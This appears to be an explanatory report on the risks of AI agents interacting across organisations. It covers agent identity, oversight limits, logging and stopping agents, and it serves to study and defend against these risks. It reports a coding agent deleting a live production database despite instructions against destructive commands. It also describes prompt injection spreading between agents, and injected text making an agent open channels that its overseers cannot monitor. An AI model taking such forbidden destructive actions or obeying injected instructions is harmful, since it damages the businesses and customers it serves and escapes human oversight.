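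The server purchase is invented, but parts of the arrangement already exist. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers for freight companies such as DHL. In both cases the agents still deal mostly with people, so a supplier who finds an offer strange can phone someone about it. Payment is becoming automated too. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to complete purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay.

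### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened:

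1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that a login credential didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
2. It looked for an access token, which works like a key, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave its holder the power to delete data.
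4. The agent sent a delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live data that PocketOS's customers were using. The deletion took nine seconds.

The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an IBM article based partly on an interview with Crane.

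This incident involved a mismatch over what a permission meant, rather than a failure between agents, since only one agent took part. PocketOS thought of the token as permission to manage web addresses, while Railway's system accepted it for any action in the account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token that were available, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed.

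Railway also handled deletions differently for people and programs. If a person deleted a volume through the website, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. If a program sent the same request through the API, the interface for software, Railway deleted the volume at once. The 48-hour safeguard was designed for people, so it did not slow the agent.

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that could no longer see their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS could not recover the deleted data, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible.

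Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Crane announced the apparently complete recovery on 27 April. The damage was therefore a few days of disruption and emergency work, not the permanent loss of three months of records that Crane's original post seemed to describe. Crane had thought the newer backups were gone because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters.

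The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it reflects what happened. The more useful evidence is that the agent deleted the volume despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked.

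### Data that leaves without its conditions

Organisations often hold data that comes with conditions on how it can be used or shared. A customer may have given a phone number for deliveries only, or a supplier may have quoted a price in confidence. Reid and colleagues call it a data obligation failure when an agent passes such data to another organisation without also passing on the permissions and duties attached to it.

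Suppose a customer buys a kettle that the supplier will send directly to their home, and gives the retailer a mobile number so that the driver can call. The retailer's purchasing agent copies the number into the order, which has a field for the number but none for marking it "delivery only". The supplier's sales agent saves it with its other contacts, as a number from a trading partner with no restriction on its use. Months later, another of the supplier's agents sends the customer an advertisement.

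Agents that communicate in free text can also disclose information that nobody requested. To explain why an order is urgent, the purchasing agent might mention that another supplier has let the retailer down, and what that supplier was charging. Reid and colleagues suggest that training models mainly to serve a single user may contribute to such leaks. An agent trained this way may not distinguish information that its organisation wants kept private from information it can share. When an agent summarises a long record, it can also leave out conditions, just as it can leave out doubts about a conclusion.

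The retailer can't reverse the transfer. It can ask the supplier to delete the number, but it can't control what the supplier's agents do with it or retrieve copies they have already sent elsewhere. Paying too much for servers is easier to fix because the company can get its money back, while a competitor that has learned a price will still know it after the number is deleted.

### The theft of Drift's access tokens

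The Drift theft of August 2025 shows how far data can travel from the people who supplied it, although a thief moved the data rather than an agent.

Drift is a chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift this way, calls it a chatbot. Drift may not have planned and acted in a loop as an agent does, but it had the kind of access to other systems that agents have. It got this access through OAuth tokens, which let one program reach data in another without a password.

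The theft began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an intruder had access to the account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took Drift customers' tokens. When Salesloft published these findings in September, it had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the cloud systems, according to CyberScoop.

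Google's advisory on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August. The thief then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google also found that the thief used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

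Estimates of how many organisations the theft affected vary because they count different things. In August, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, but others may not yet have confirmed a loss. Cloudflare puts the number in the hundreds.

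Cloudflare's timeline shows how slowly the news travelled compared with the data:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The thief enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 August | The thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce for all its customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
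| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers |

Those customers had written to Cloudflare for technical help and had no reason to think about Drift. Some had pasted logs, passwords or keys into their messages, although Cloudflare did not ask for them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 access tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving them. But it could not take back the contact details or replace passwords for other companies' systems, so it told customers to treat everything they had shared in support cases as compromised.

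The thief needed only the access that customers had given Drift, and no account of the theft suggests that anyone manipulated Drift's language model. A supplier that connects its agent to hundreds of companies may hold keys to all of their systems, so one break-in can expose them all. Any software with stored access to its customers' systems has this weakness, but it becomes more serious as companies give agents access to more systems.

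### Changes and outages at suppliers

Salesloft cut Drift's connections on 20 August, and the agent lost its access to Salesforce at every customer at once. Cloudflare had not yet heard about the theft and had no indication that Salesloft's action might concern its own systems. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace, and Google later disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. The link between Salesforce and Salesloft returned on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek. The suppliers had good reason to act quickly, but their customers had no say in when the agent stopped.

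An outage can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose the carrier's freight agent runs on a model from an outside provider, and the provider's service goes down. The carrier stops taking bookings, so the supplier can't ship the kettles. The retailer, which has no contract with the model provider and may not know its name, sees only that the order's state is still "working".

Keeping a second supplier for such days might not protect the retailer. Reid and colleagues expect counterparties to rely on the same few commercial models, and a company usually can't see which ones its partners use. The second supplier's carrier might depend on the provider that has just failed, in which case two companies that look like independent alternatives would stop at the same time.

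A change of model can be harder to notice than an outage because the agent keeps working. If a provider withdraws the model behind the supplier's sales agent, the supplier has to move the agent to another one. The agent may keep its name, its A2A card and its permissions. The new model may be better on average but still handle some orders differently. For example, the old agent might have asked before replacing an unavailable kettle with a similar one, while the new agent does so without asking. The supplier can repeat its tests if it knows about the change. The retailer, whose own agent hasn't changed, may not learn of it until the wrong kettles arrive.

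Suppliers also change their interfaces. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway began applying its 48-hour delay to deletions requested through the API as well, according to Abdelwahab. This is safer, but it changes what happens when existing agents and scripts send the same request. For example, a company's agent might delete a volume because a customer has asked for their personal data to be erased. If the agent's instructions date from before the change, it may report that the data is gone when it will still exist for another two days.

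Longer notice, such as the twelve months or more given for MCP's old logging feature, would let customers adapt. But Railway could hardly have waited that long, because every customer with a similar token would have remained at risk. Customers need a supplier to keep its software stable and to repair it quickly, and these needs sometimes conflict.

### Malicious instructions in ordinary text

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in a web page, message or document that the model reads. According to Fortune (2026), these instructions can be completely invisible to human readers. If the agent can send messages or spend money, the attacker may be able to make it do so.

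These instructions can spread between organisations, because an agent that has followed one may repeat it in output that another organisation's agent reads. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes this risk as structural in networks of agents, because each agent's output becomes input for others. Reid and colleagues compare the spread to that of a computer virus and note that a compromised agent could reword the instruction as it passes it on. Each organisation might see only a small oddity, such as a strangely worded request from a partner's agent, and have no way to connect it with what others have seen.

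Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gives some idea of how common prompt injection attempts are. The agents belong to many different people, who configure their personalities and topics. *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) counted 506 prompt injection attempts in 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from a 72-hour period. That is about 2% of the posts and comments, if none contained more than one attempt. One actor was responsible for 61% of the attempts in a subgroup that targeted software interfaces.

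Riegler and Gautam conclude that manipulation between agents is effective, but a count of attempts doesn't show how many succeeded.

A larger study by the security company 10a Labs (2026), *When Agents Talk*, covered 228,684 posts over 17 days. 10a Labs classified 1.48% of them as explicitly malicious, a category that includes scams and attempts to steal login details or make agents install untrustworthy add-ons. The study's headline figure of 18.28% harmful posts is much less informative, because most of those posts fell into a category for manipulative rhetoric that 10a Labs warns may be too broad.

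The malicious posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, so an agent looking for practical advice could come across them during a legitimate task.

An experiment described by The Decoder provides better evidence that agents act on what they read. Researchers published harmless posts on Moltbook with links to a website they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 separate agent installations in over 70 countries had visited the site, and the researchers deliberately went no further. An agent might follow a link in normal reading, so the experiment shows how many agents a post can reach, but not how many would obey a harmful command. Crude injections failed in the researchers' laboratory tests, which suggests that many of the 506 attempts may have failed too.

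People can also post on Moltbook through agents' accounts, and 10a Labs cites an estimate that people may influence most of the active accounts. Riegler describes humans manipulating bots, as well as bots manipulating one another, in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, a page from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where he and Gautam work. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents attack other agents on their own initiative. But a malicious post poses the same risk to an agent that reads it whether a person or a program wrote it.

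Most companies have no reason to send an agent to Moltbook, but some have agents that read industry forums, reviews or social media. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which instructions from such a source spread within hours to organisations with no connection to the original site. Two findings make this more plausible. Moltbook had a flaw that let outsiders edit existing posts, so a post could become malicious after someone had checked it. The security company Zenity Labs also demonstrated that injected text could make an agent open a new chat connection to an attacker's bot. The compromised agent could then communicate outside the channels its organisation monitors.

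### Markets in which many agents react at once

Agents can also cause harm without communicating with one another, if large numbers of them respond to the same signal in the same way. Reid and colleagues imagine a market, such as household energy, with a few sellers and many agents that shop for the best deal. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large part of the market switches to it almost at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. Each agent gets its user a good price, but the sellers face sharp swings in demand.

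The closest historical parallel is the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. Trading algorithms contributed to it, but they were not language models. For agents based on language models, the evidence so far consists of simulations and analogies. In the GovSim simulations, models shared a limited resource such as a fishery and usually exhausted it quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. In other simulations, pricing agents have settled on high prices without being told to collude.

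It is hard to know how well the stock-market analogy fits. Shares change hands in fractions of a second, while a household that changes its energy supplier may have to wait for days or pay an exit fee, and these delays and fees dampen sudden swings. But agents built on the same few models may differ much less than human shoppers do in how often they compare prices and how much they care, so more of them could switch at the same time.

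## Can people still see and stop what connected agents do?

Suppose an employee of the retailer notices the order for 1,000 kettles after it has gone to the supplier. The employee needs to find out which agents handled it, what each did and who each was acting for, and someone has to intervene before the kettles ship. If the retailer owned all five agents, it could look for the answers in its own systems. But four organisations own them, and Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs, identity system and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless somebody connects them.

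| What people need to know | Within the retailer | Across all four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist | A central registry can list every approved agent | The retailer knows of the supplier's sales agent, but perhaps not the carrier's or the broker's |
| What they did | One set of logs covers instructions, tool calls and results | Each company keeps its own log, with its own task identifiers |
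| For whom they acted | The login system can tie each agent to an employee or a team | A signature may point to a company, but not to the manager who approved the order |
| Whether anyone can intervene in time | An administrator can switch the agent off | The retailer has to ask the supplier, who has to ask the carrier |

### Agents missing from the list

The retailer may not have a complete list even of its own agents. *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) presents a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, a security vendor. Of the organisations surveyed, 68% claimed high visibility into their agents and automated workflows. Yet 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that their security or IT staff had not known about, and 65% had experienced a security incident involving an agent. All of those incidents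 affected the business, most often by exposing data.

If the three percentages describe the same respondents, at least half of the organisations claimed high visibility and also found an unknown agent, and at least a third claimed high visibility and also had an incident. These answers may be consistent, because a company that searches thoroughly will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, and an incident can involve an agent that the company already knew about.

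The Cloud Security Alliance explains the gap by distinguishing two standards of visibility. A company may know enough about its agents to run and repair them day to day, but not enough to be confident it has found every agent and limited what each can do. The stricter standard matters because many companies let agents work within set limits and step in only when something unusual happens. An agent the company hasn't found may have no limits, in which case nothing it does will trigger a warning.

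Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, found a similar pattern in a survey it commissioned in March 2026. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reports that 90% of 292 executives were confident of their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of 492 office workers had used an AI tool without approval. "AI tools" includes chatbots, so fewer than 52% may have used an unapproved agent. The share of workers who had used an unapproved tool ranged from about a third in France and Germany to two thirds in the United States. Both Okta and Token Security benefit if companies conclude that they can't see their agents.

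### More actions than people can review

Even a company that knows about all its agents may not have enough people to check what they do. Oversight saturation occurs when agents act faster than human reviewers can check their actions.

Suppose the retailer's agents take 2,000 consequential actions a day, such as orders, refunds and price changes, and each takes three minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours a day, which would require 12.5 people working eight-hour days. One person could review 5% of them in five hours.

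But more errors would get through. If 1% of the actions are wrong, there are 20 errors a day. Suppose the retailer's selection rule picks out 70% of them and the reviewer spots 80% of those. The reviewer then sees 14 errors and catches about 11. About nine still get through, six because the rule didn't select them and about three because the reviewer approved them.

| What the retailer reviews | Reviewers needed | Errors caught, out of 20 | Errors that pass |
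|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 5%, chosen by a rule that finds 70% of errors | 0.6 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 0.6 | 0.8 | 19.2 |

The middle row assumes a very good rule, because the twentieth of actions it selects includes 14 of the 20 errors. Selecting actions by the agent's own confidence probably wouldn't do as well, since for most models in the Princeton customer-service tests this worked no better than choosing cases at random. A simple rule can work well for errors that somebody has anticipated. For example, the retailer could hold any order more than twice as large as its previous largest. This would stop the order for 1,000 kettles, but not an order for 100 kettles of the wrong model.

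The top row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers stay as alert when 1 action in 100 is wrong as they would with a selected queue, where 14 in 100 are wrong.

Hiring enough reviewers also doesn't guarantee that they act in time. If the agents took one action every five seconds, they would finish all 2,000 in under three hours, while the 12.5 reviewers would need all day. The retailer would have to either hold each action until someone had checked it or let it go ahead and look for errors afterwards. If the retailer, supplier, carrier and broker each held the order for half a working day, the kettles would leave two working days later. If nobody held it, the freight agent might book a ship before the retailer's reviewer had opened the order.

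The retailer doesn't fully control how much its staff have to review either. It decides how many agents to run, but a supplier's agent that sends a revised offer every minute adds to the staff's work, whether or not they have time for it.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who have to approve too many requests may stop reading them. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this consent fatigue and compares it to a known attack on logins. In that attack, someone who has stolen a password sends the owner repeated login prompts until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks for permission too often can have the same effect even when nobody intends harm, because its user learns to click "allow" to keep the work moving.

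The records are then misleading, because they show that a person approved an action that nobody considered. NIST warns that this undermines the accountability approvals should provide.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation too much, even when there is time to check it and evidence that it is wrong. A tired reviewer might approve the kettle order without reading it, whereas a reviewer with automation bias might read "1,000", find it odd, and assume there was a reason for it. Sending fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it may do little about automation bias. The bias could grow as agents improve, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct orders in a row has good grounds to expect the next one to be correct.

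NIST's warning draws on experience with login prompts and on comments from industry, not on measurements of how often people wrongly approve agents' actions. The 80% detection rate in the example above is an assumption. A company could measure its own rate by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many its staff catch.

NIST mentions "flight plans" for agents' actions, which a person approves in advance, as one way to reduce fatigue. This should work best when the agent's actions are predictable. When an agent negotiates with another company's agent, nobody can foresee the other agent's replies, so the plan will either be vague or need frequent amendments.

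### For whom is the agent acting?

An agent that logs in with an employee's password leaves records that look like the employee's own activity. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

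Many companies don't appear to give each agent its own identity. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note in which 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, and 68% could not reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. These figures are only a rough guide, because the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods and is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

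A company knows even less about the agents that visit its website. Arkose Labs, a security company, examined agent sessions that it had classified as legitimate. According to Stojan, 97.7% of them carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose Labs sells a product that classifies visiting agents, so it benefits if companies believe they can't identify agents on their own. It also decides which agents are legitimate by its own criteria, which are based on behaviour rather than identity.

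Even so, a high figure is plausible, because few agents could identify themselves reliably. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they were at the end of 2025. Only seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections, so they looked like human visitors. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI.

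A shop could block every agent that doesn't identify itself, but it would probably lose real customers. Arkose Labs classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions by known bots.

### What a signature proves

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its web requests. It used a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, which works roughly as follows:

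1. The developer creates two linked keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. When the agent sends a request to a shop's website, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of that request.
3. The shop's software checks the signature against the published key.
4. If someone has changed the signed parts, or signed them with a different key, the check fails.

As with a signed agent card, a valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed those parts and that nobody has changed them since. If OpenAI has kept its key secret, the shop can conclude that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. But the signature doesn't show which customer the agent is working for, whether that customer wanted the purchase, or whether the request makes sense. If the retailer's purchasing agent signed its orders, its signature would be as valid on an order for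 1,000 kettles as on one for 100. An agent following an attacker's hidden instructions could also sign its requests.

Signatures are still a big improvement on the keys and tokens that many agents use. NIST points out that an ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, which is why the thief in the Drift case could use the stolen ones. Newer methods, such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, require the sender to prove that it also has a private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. These methods don't prevent an agent from misusing its own access.

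An agent has to be linked to a person or company before others can tell whom it acts for. Chan and colleagues call this identity binding, which they divide into checking a legal identity and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's number plate, which can be traced to the owner through a registry. They also propose certificates to confirm facts such as which tools an agent can use or how much autonomy it has. An agent ID would hold this information for a particular instance of an agent.

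With all this in place, the supplier could check that the order came from the retailer's purchasing agent and that the retailer is a real company. It still couldn't be sure the agent had authority to place this order. In the server purchase described earlier, the agent's identity stayed the same while its spending limit fell, so the seller would have had to recheck the limit at the time of sale, using a service the buyer kept up to date.

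### Signed records and shared logs

Companies can also sign their records of what agents did. For the kettle order, a shared system might work like this:

1. Each time an agent acts, the software around it records the time, the agent's identifier, the authority it was using, what it received and what it did. The model does not write this record itself.
2. The software adds a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If anyone later changes or removes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match.
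3. The software signs the new entry and stores a copy where the agent can't alter it.
4. At each handoff, the sender includes an identifier for the whole order. The recipient signs a receipt that contains this identifier and a fingerprint of the message it received.
5. If something goes wrong, the companies look up the identifier and compare their entries.

The receipts could show where the wrong number came from. If the supplier's receipt matches a message for 1,000 kettles, the supplier didn't introduce the error, so the retailer can look for the mistake in its own records.

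The receipts also make it harder for a company to secretly rewrite its private log. A company that holds its own signing key could rewrite the entire log and compute new fingerprints, and the result would look consistent, but another company with a copy of an old fingerprint could detect the change. In Stojan's article, Jai Dargan, chief executive of Hydden, similarly argues that agents might edit records they can access, and recommends keeping a record that they can't access and that allows additions but no changes.

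A signed log can be intact and still be wrong or incomplete. The signature doesn't show that the software recorded every action, or that the stock count in an entry matched the number of kettles on the shelf. Shared logs also don't settle disagreements over meaning, such as the one over the "deadline" field.

People also need to understand what the records contain. Current models reason and communicate in human language because they learned from human writing, but Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to work more efficiently may push them towards shorter forms that people can't read. No single company can prevent this, since a retailer that insists on plain language for its own agents still depends on what its suppliers' developers do.

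For now, users of many products can't see in much detail what their agents do. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

### Stopping an agent and the agents it started

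Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent has started three worker agents, which compare prices, check delivery dates and send orders. An administrator who switches off only the purchasing agent may leave the workers running. To stop the whole job, the administrator has to:

1. prevent the purchasing agent from taking any new action;
2. cancel its credentials and any it has passed on;
3. stop the workers and any agents they have started;
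4. remove scheduled runs and messages that are still waiting in a queue;
5. find out what the agents have already done, and reverse it where possible.

Cancelling a credential may not take effect immediately. Some access tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time, and a service may accept them without checking with the issuer that they are still valid. If such a token lasts an hour, an agent could keep placing orders for up to an hour after a manager withdraws its permission. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay, but agents must renew them more often.

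The administrator also needs to know which agent started which. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent generally pass on only some of its own permissions. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that would carry information about authority along a series of calls and narrow that authority at each step. This works best when the series is short. WorkOS says on its company blog that NIST treats the case in which one agent starts a second and the second calls a third as an open question.

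Products differ in how well they support even a simple stop. According to Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents in the Index had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four lacked one even though they could act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. Some business platforms only let an administrator stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer worried about one purchasing agent might hesitate to do either, since that could also shut down customer service.

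The retailer can't revoke the supplier's sales agent's access, because that agent acted on the order with permissions from the supplier. As in the server purchase, the retailer can only ask the supplier to cancel the order. If the supplier agrees, it then has to cancel the freight booking, and the carrier has to withdraw the customs papers. Each request can fail, and a delay in one holds up the next.

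The retailer can't undo its mistake because it doesn't control the supplier's agent, but giving it a switch to stop that agent would create a worse problem. The same agent may serve hundreds of other customers, and anyone who stole the retailer's credentials could halt the supplier's business.

Chan and colleagues suggest two measures that would extend people's control a little further. A rollback system would let someone void or undo certain actions, though for actions between two companies, both would have to agree in advance which ones. A certifier could also revoke an agent's certificate, and other companies' agents would then refuse to deal with it, much as web browsers warn people about insecure sites. This would isolate a faulty agent without anyone having to switch it off. Revocation would work only if the other companies checked certificates before each deal, and it would not bring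 back kettles that had already been shipped.

### What developers disclose about safety

A retailer that can't inspect its supplier's agent could look for published information about it, but would often find little. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

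A developer with a missing entry may still have done testing. The researchers used public information and gave the companies four weeks to correct it, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Some of their developers may share more with paying customers under contract, although that wouldn't help a customer's trading partners.

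The supplier may not know the answers either. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with HubSpot's agent builder as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour. If the retailer asked the supplier how its sales agent handles unusual orders, the supplier might have to ask its own software provider, which has never seen the supplier's instructions.

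### The case against full visibility

Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* that many ways to make agents more visible and controllable may conflict with privacy and security. Their paper reports on a workshop about agents held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The loss of privacy is most obvious when agents work for individuals. A personal agent might buy medicine, compare insurers and look for a new job. If it presented the same verified identity everywhere, the companies it dealt with could combine their records into a detailed account of its user's life. At work, a complete log of an assistant's activity could let an employer follow an employee's messages and meetings minute by minute.

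Companies also have secrets to protect. The purchasing agent's log may contain the highest price the retailer was willing to pay and the offers from other suppliers. A supplier that could read the log would have a large advantage in the next negotiation.

Detailed logs also attract thieves. NIST notes that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. The Drift thief searched stolen customer records for such credentials. A log shared by four companies can leak from any of them.

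Some developers object even to basic identification. Staufer and colleagues report that Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, defends ignoring websites' instructions to automated visitors by saying that its assistants work just like a human assistant. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity is partly right, since people can usually browse a shop without showing identification, but a shop has more reason to want agents to identify themselves, because an agent can visit far more shops than a person can and may obey text hidden in a page.

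Selective disclosure would avoid some of this conflict by revealing only what each party needs to know. Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. The identity might be visible only to authorised parties, for example for legal action, or the agent might prove that a real person is responsible for it without showing who. Similarly, the purchasing agent could prove that it has authority for a $15,000 order without revealing its $20,000 limit.

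Another option is for a trusted intermediary to hold the identity. The supplier would then deal with an agent it can't name, knowing that someone could trace the agent's principal after a serious dispute. But the intermediary might learn who trades with whom, and it would have to decide when a dispute was serious enough to justify revealing an identity.

Pooled monitoring lets organisations look for common threats without giving each other their raw data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that banks use to exchange payment messages. In the trial, thirteen banks detected fraud better by sharing patterns rather than customer data. Companies with connected agents could use a similar system to notice that the same strange request had reached many of them within an hour.

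The Swift trial was about fraud, though, and patterns across thousands of transactions won't show who changed one order from 100 kettles to 1,000. The companies need the details of that order to find out. They could routinely exchange only identifiers and signed receipts, and agree to open the relevant parts of their logs after an incident.

### Unsettled standards for agent identity

These arrangements depend on companies recognising each other's identifiers, and the standards for those identifiers are still at an early stage. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work in February 2026 with Booth, Fisher and colleagues' concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST launched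 a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative later that month, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, NIST followed it with design principles, which Booth (2026) introduced on the agency's blog in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

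NCCoE has yet to publish a draft project description and is still inviting feedback. So far, its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page offers a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.)

In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, Jadhav (2026) explains that they cover how to issue, check and revoke tokens, including when one organisation accepts another's logins. The guidelines are for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but other companies could use the same methods for agents' tokens.

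The agent project may leave out the hardest cases. *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a planned demonstration that would cover agents in enterprise settings but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the retailer manage its own stock agent and perhaps deal with a known supplier, but it would be less useful to a shop visited by consumers' agents.

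Other groups are working on how to authorise agents, and their proposals overlap. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares three of them. Two are called AAuth, though different people developed them independently. One of these has gone to the OpenID Foundation as input for its work, and the other would extend OAuth, the standard behind the tokens that Drift used. The third proposal comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If the retailer adopts one system and the supplier another, each may be able to identify all its own agents but have no way to check the other's.

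## Which design measures contain errors, and what do they cost?

A company can change how its own agents work without anyone else's agreement, but it needs its trading partners to agree on a shared definition of "deadline". Only the operator of a marketplace can pause every agent that trades there. Experiments support several of the measures a company can take alone. The support for measures that involve other organisations is mostly expert judgement, chiefly from Reid and colleagues, who describe many of them but do not quantify their drawbacks.

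### Checks on the kettle order

If each of the five agents in the kettle order is right 95% of the time and nobody corrects errors, the order succeeds 77% of the time. If the companies check each agent's output before anyone acts on it, and the checks catch and repair 80% of errors, the share of steps with an uncorrected error falls from 5% to 1%. The order then succeeds 95% of the time (0.99^5).

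The success rate depends largely on how many errors the checker catches. If it tends to miss the same errors as the agents and catches only 40% of them, 3% of steps still contain an error, and the order succeeds 86% of the time (0.97^5).

Checks also stop correct work. If each of five checks wrongly stops 2% of correct outputs, about 96 out of 1,000 faultless orders will be stopped at least once (1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%). If an employee needs 15 minutes to release each of these orders, releasing them all takes 24 hours of work.

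| Arrangement | Orders that succeed | Faultless orders halted at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 77% | None |
| Five checks that each catch 40% of errors | 86% | 10% |
| Five checks that each catch 80% of errors | 95% | 10% |
| One check at the end that catches 80% of wrong orders | 95% | 2% |

In theory, the single check at the end does as well as five good ones and causes far fewer false alarms. But it comes after the supplier has packed the kettles and the carrier has booked a ship, so fixing an error may be expensive or impossible. It also requires someone who can see both the retailer's stock count and the customs papers, and none of the four companies can see both.

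All the detection and false-alarm rates here are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that repairs never introduce new errors and, for the five checks, that nobody later catches an error that a check has missed.

### Using a fixed workflow instead of an agent

The simplest measure is to avoid using an agent. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider first whether a fixed workflow would be enough. If the retailer always reorders 100 kettles when fewer than 20 are left, a few lines of ordinary code can place the order, and that code will never order 1,000.

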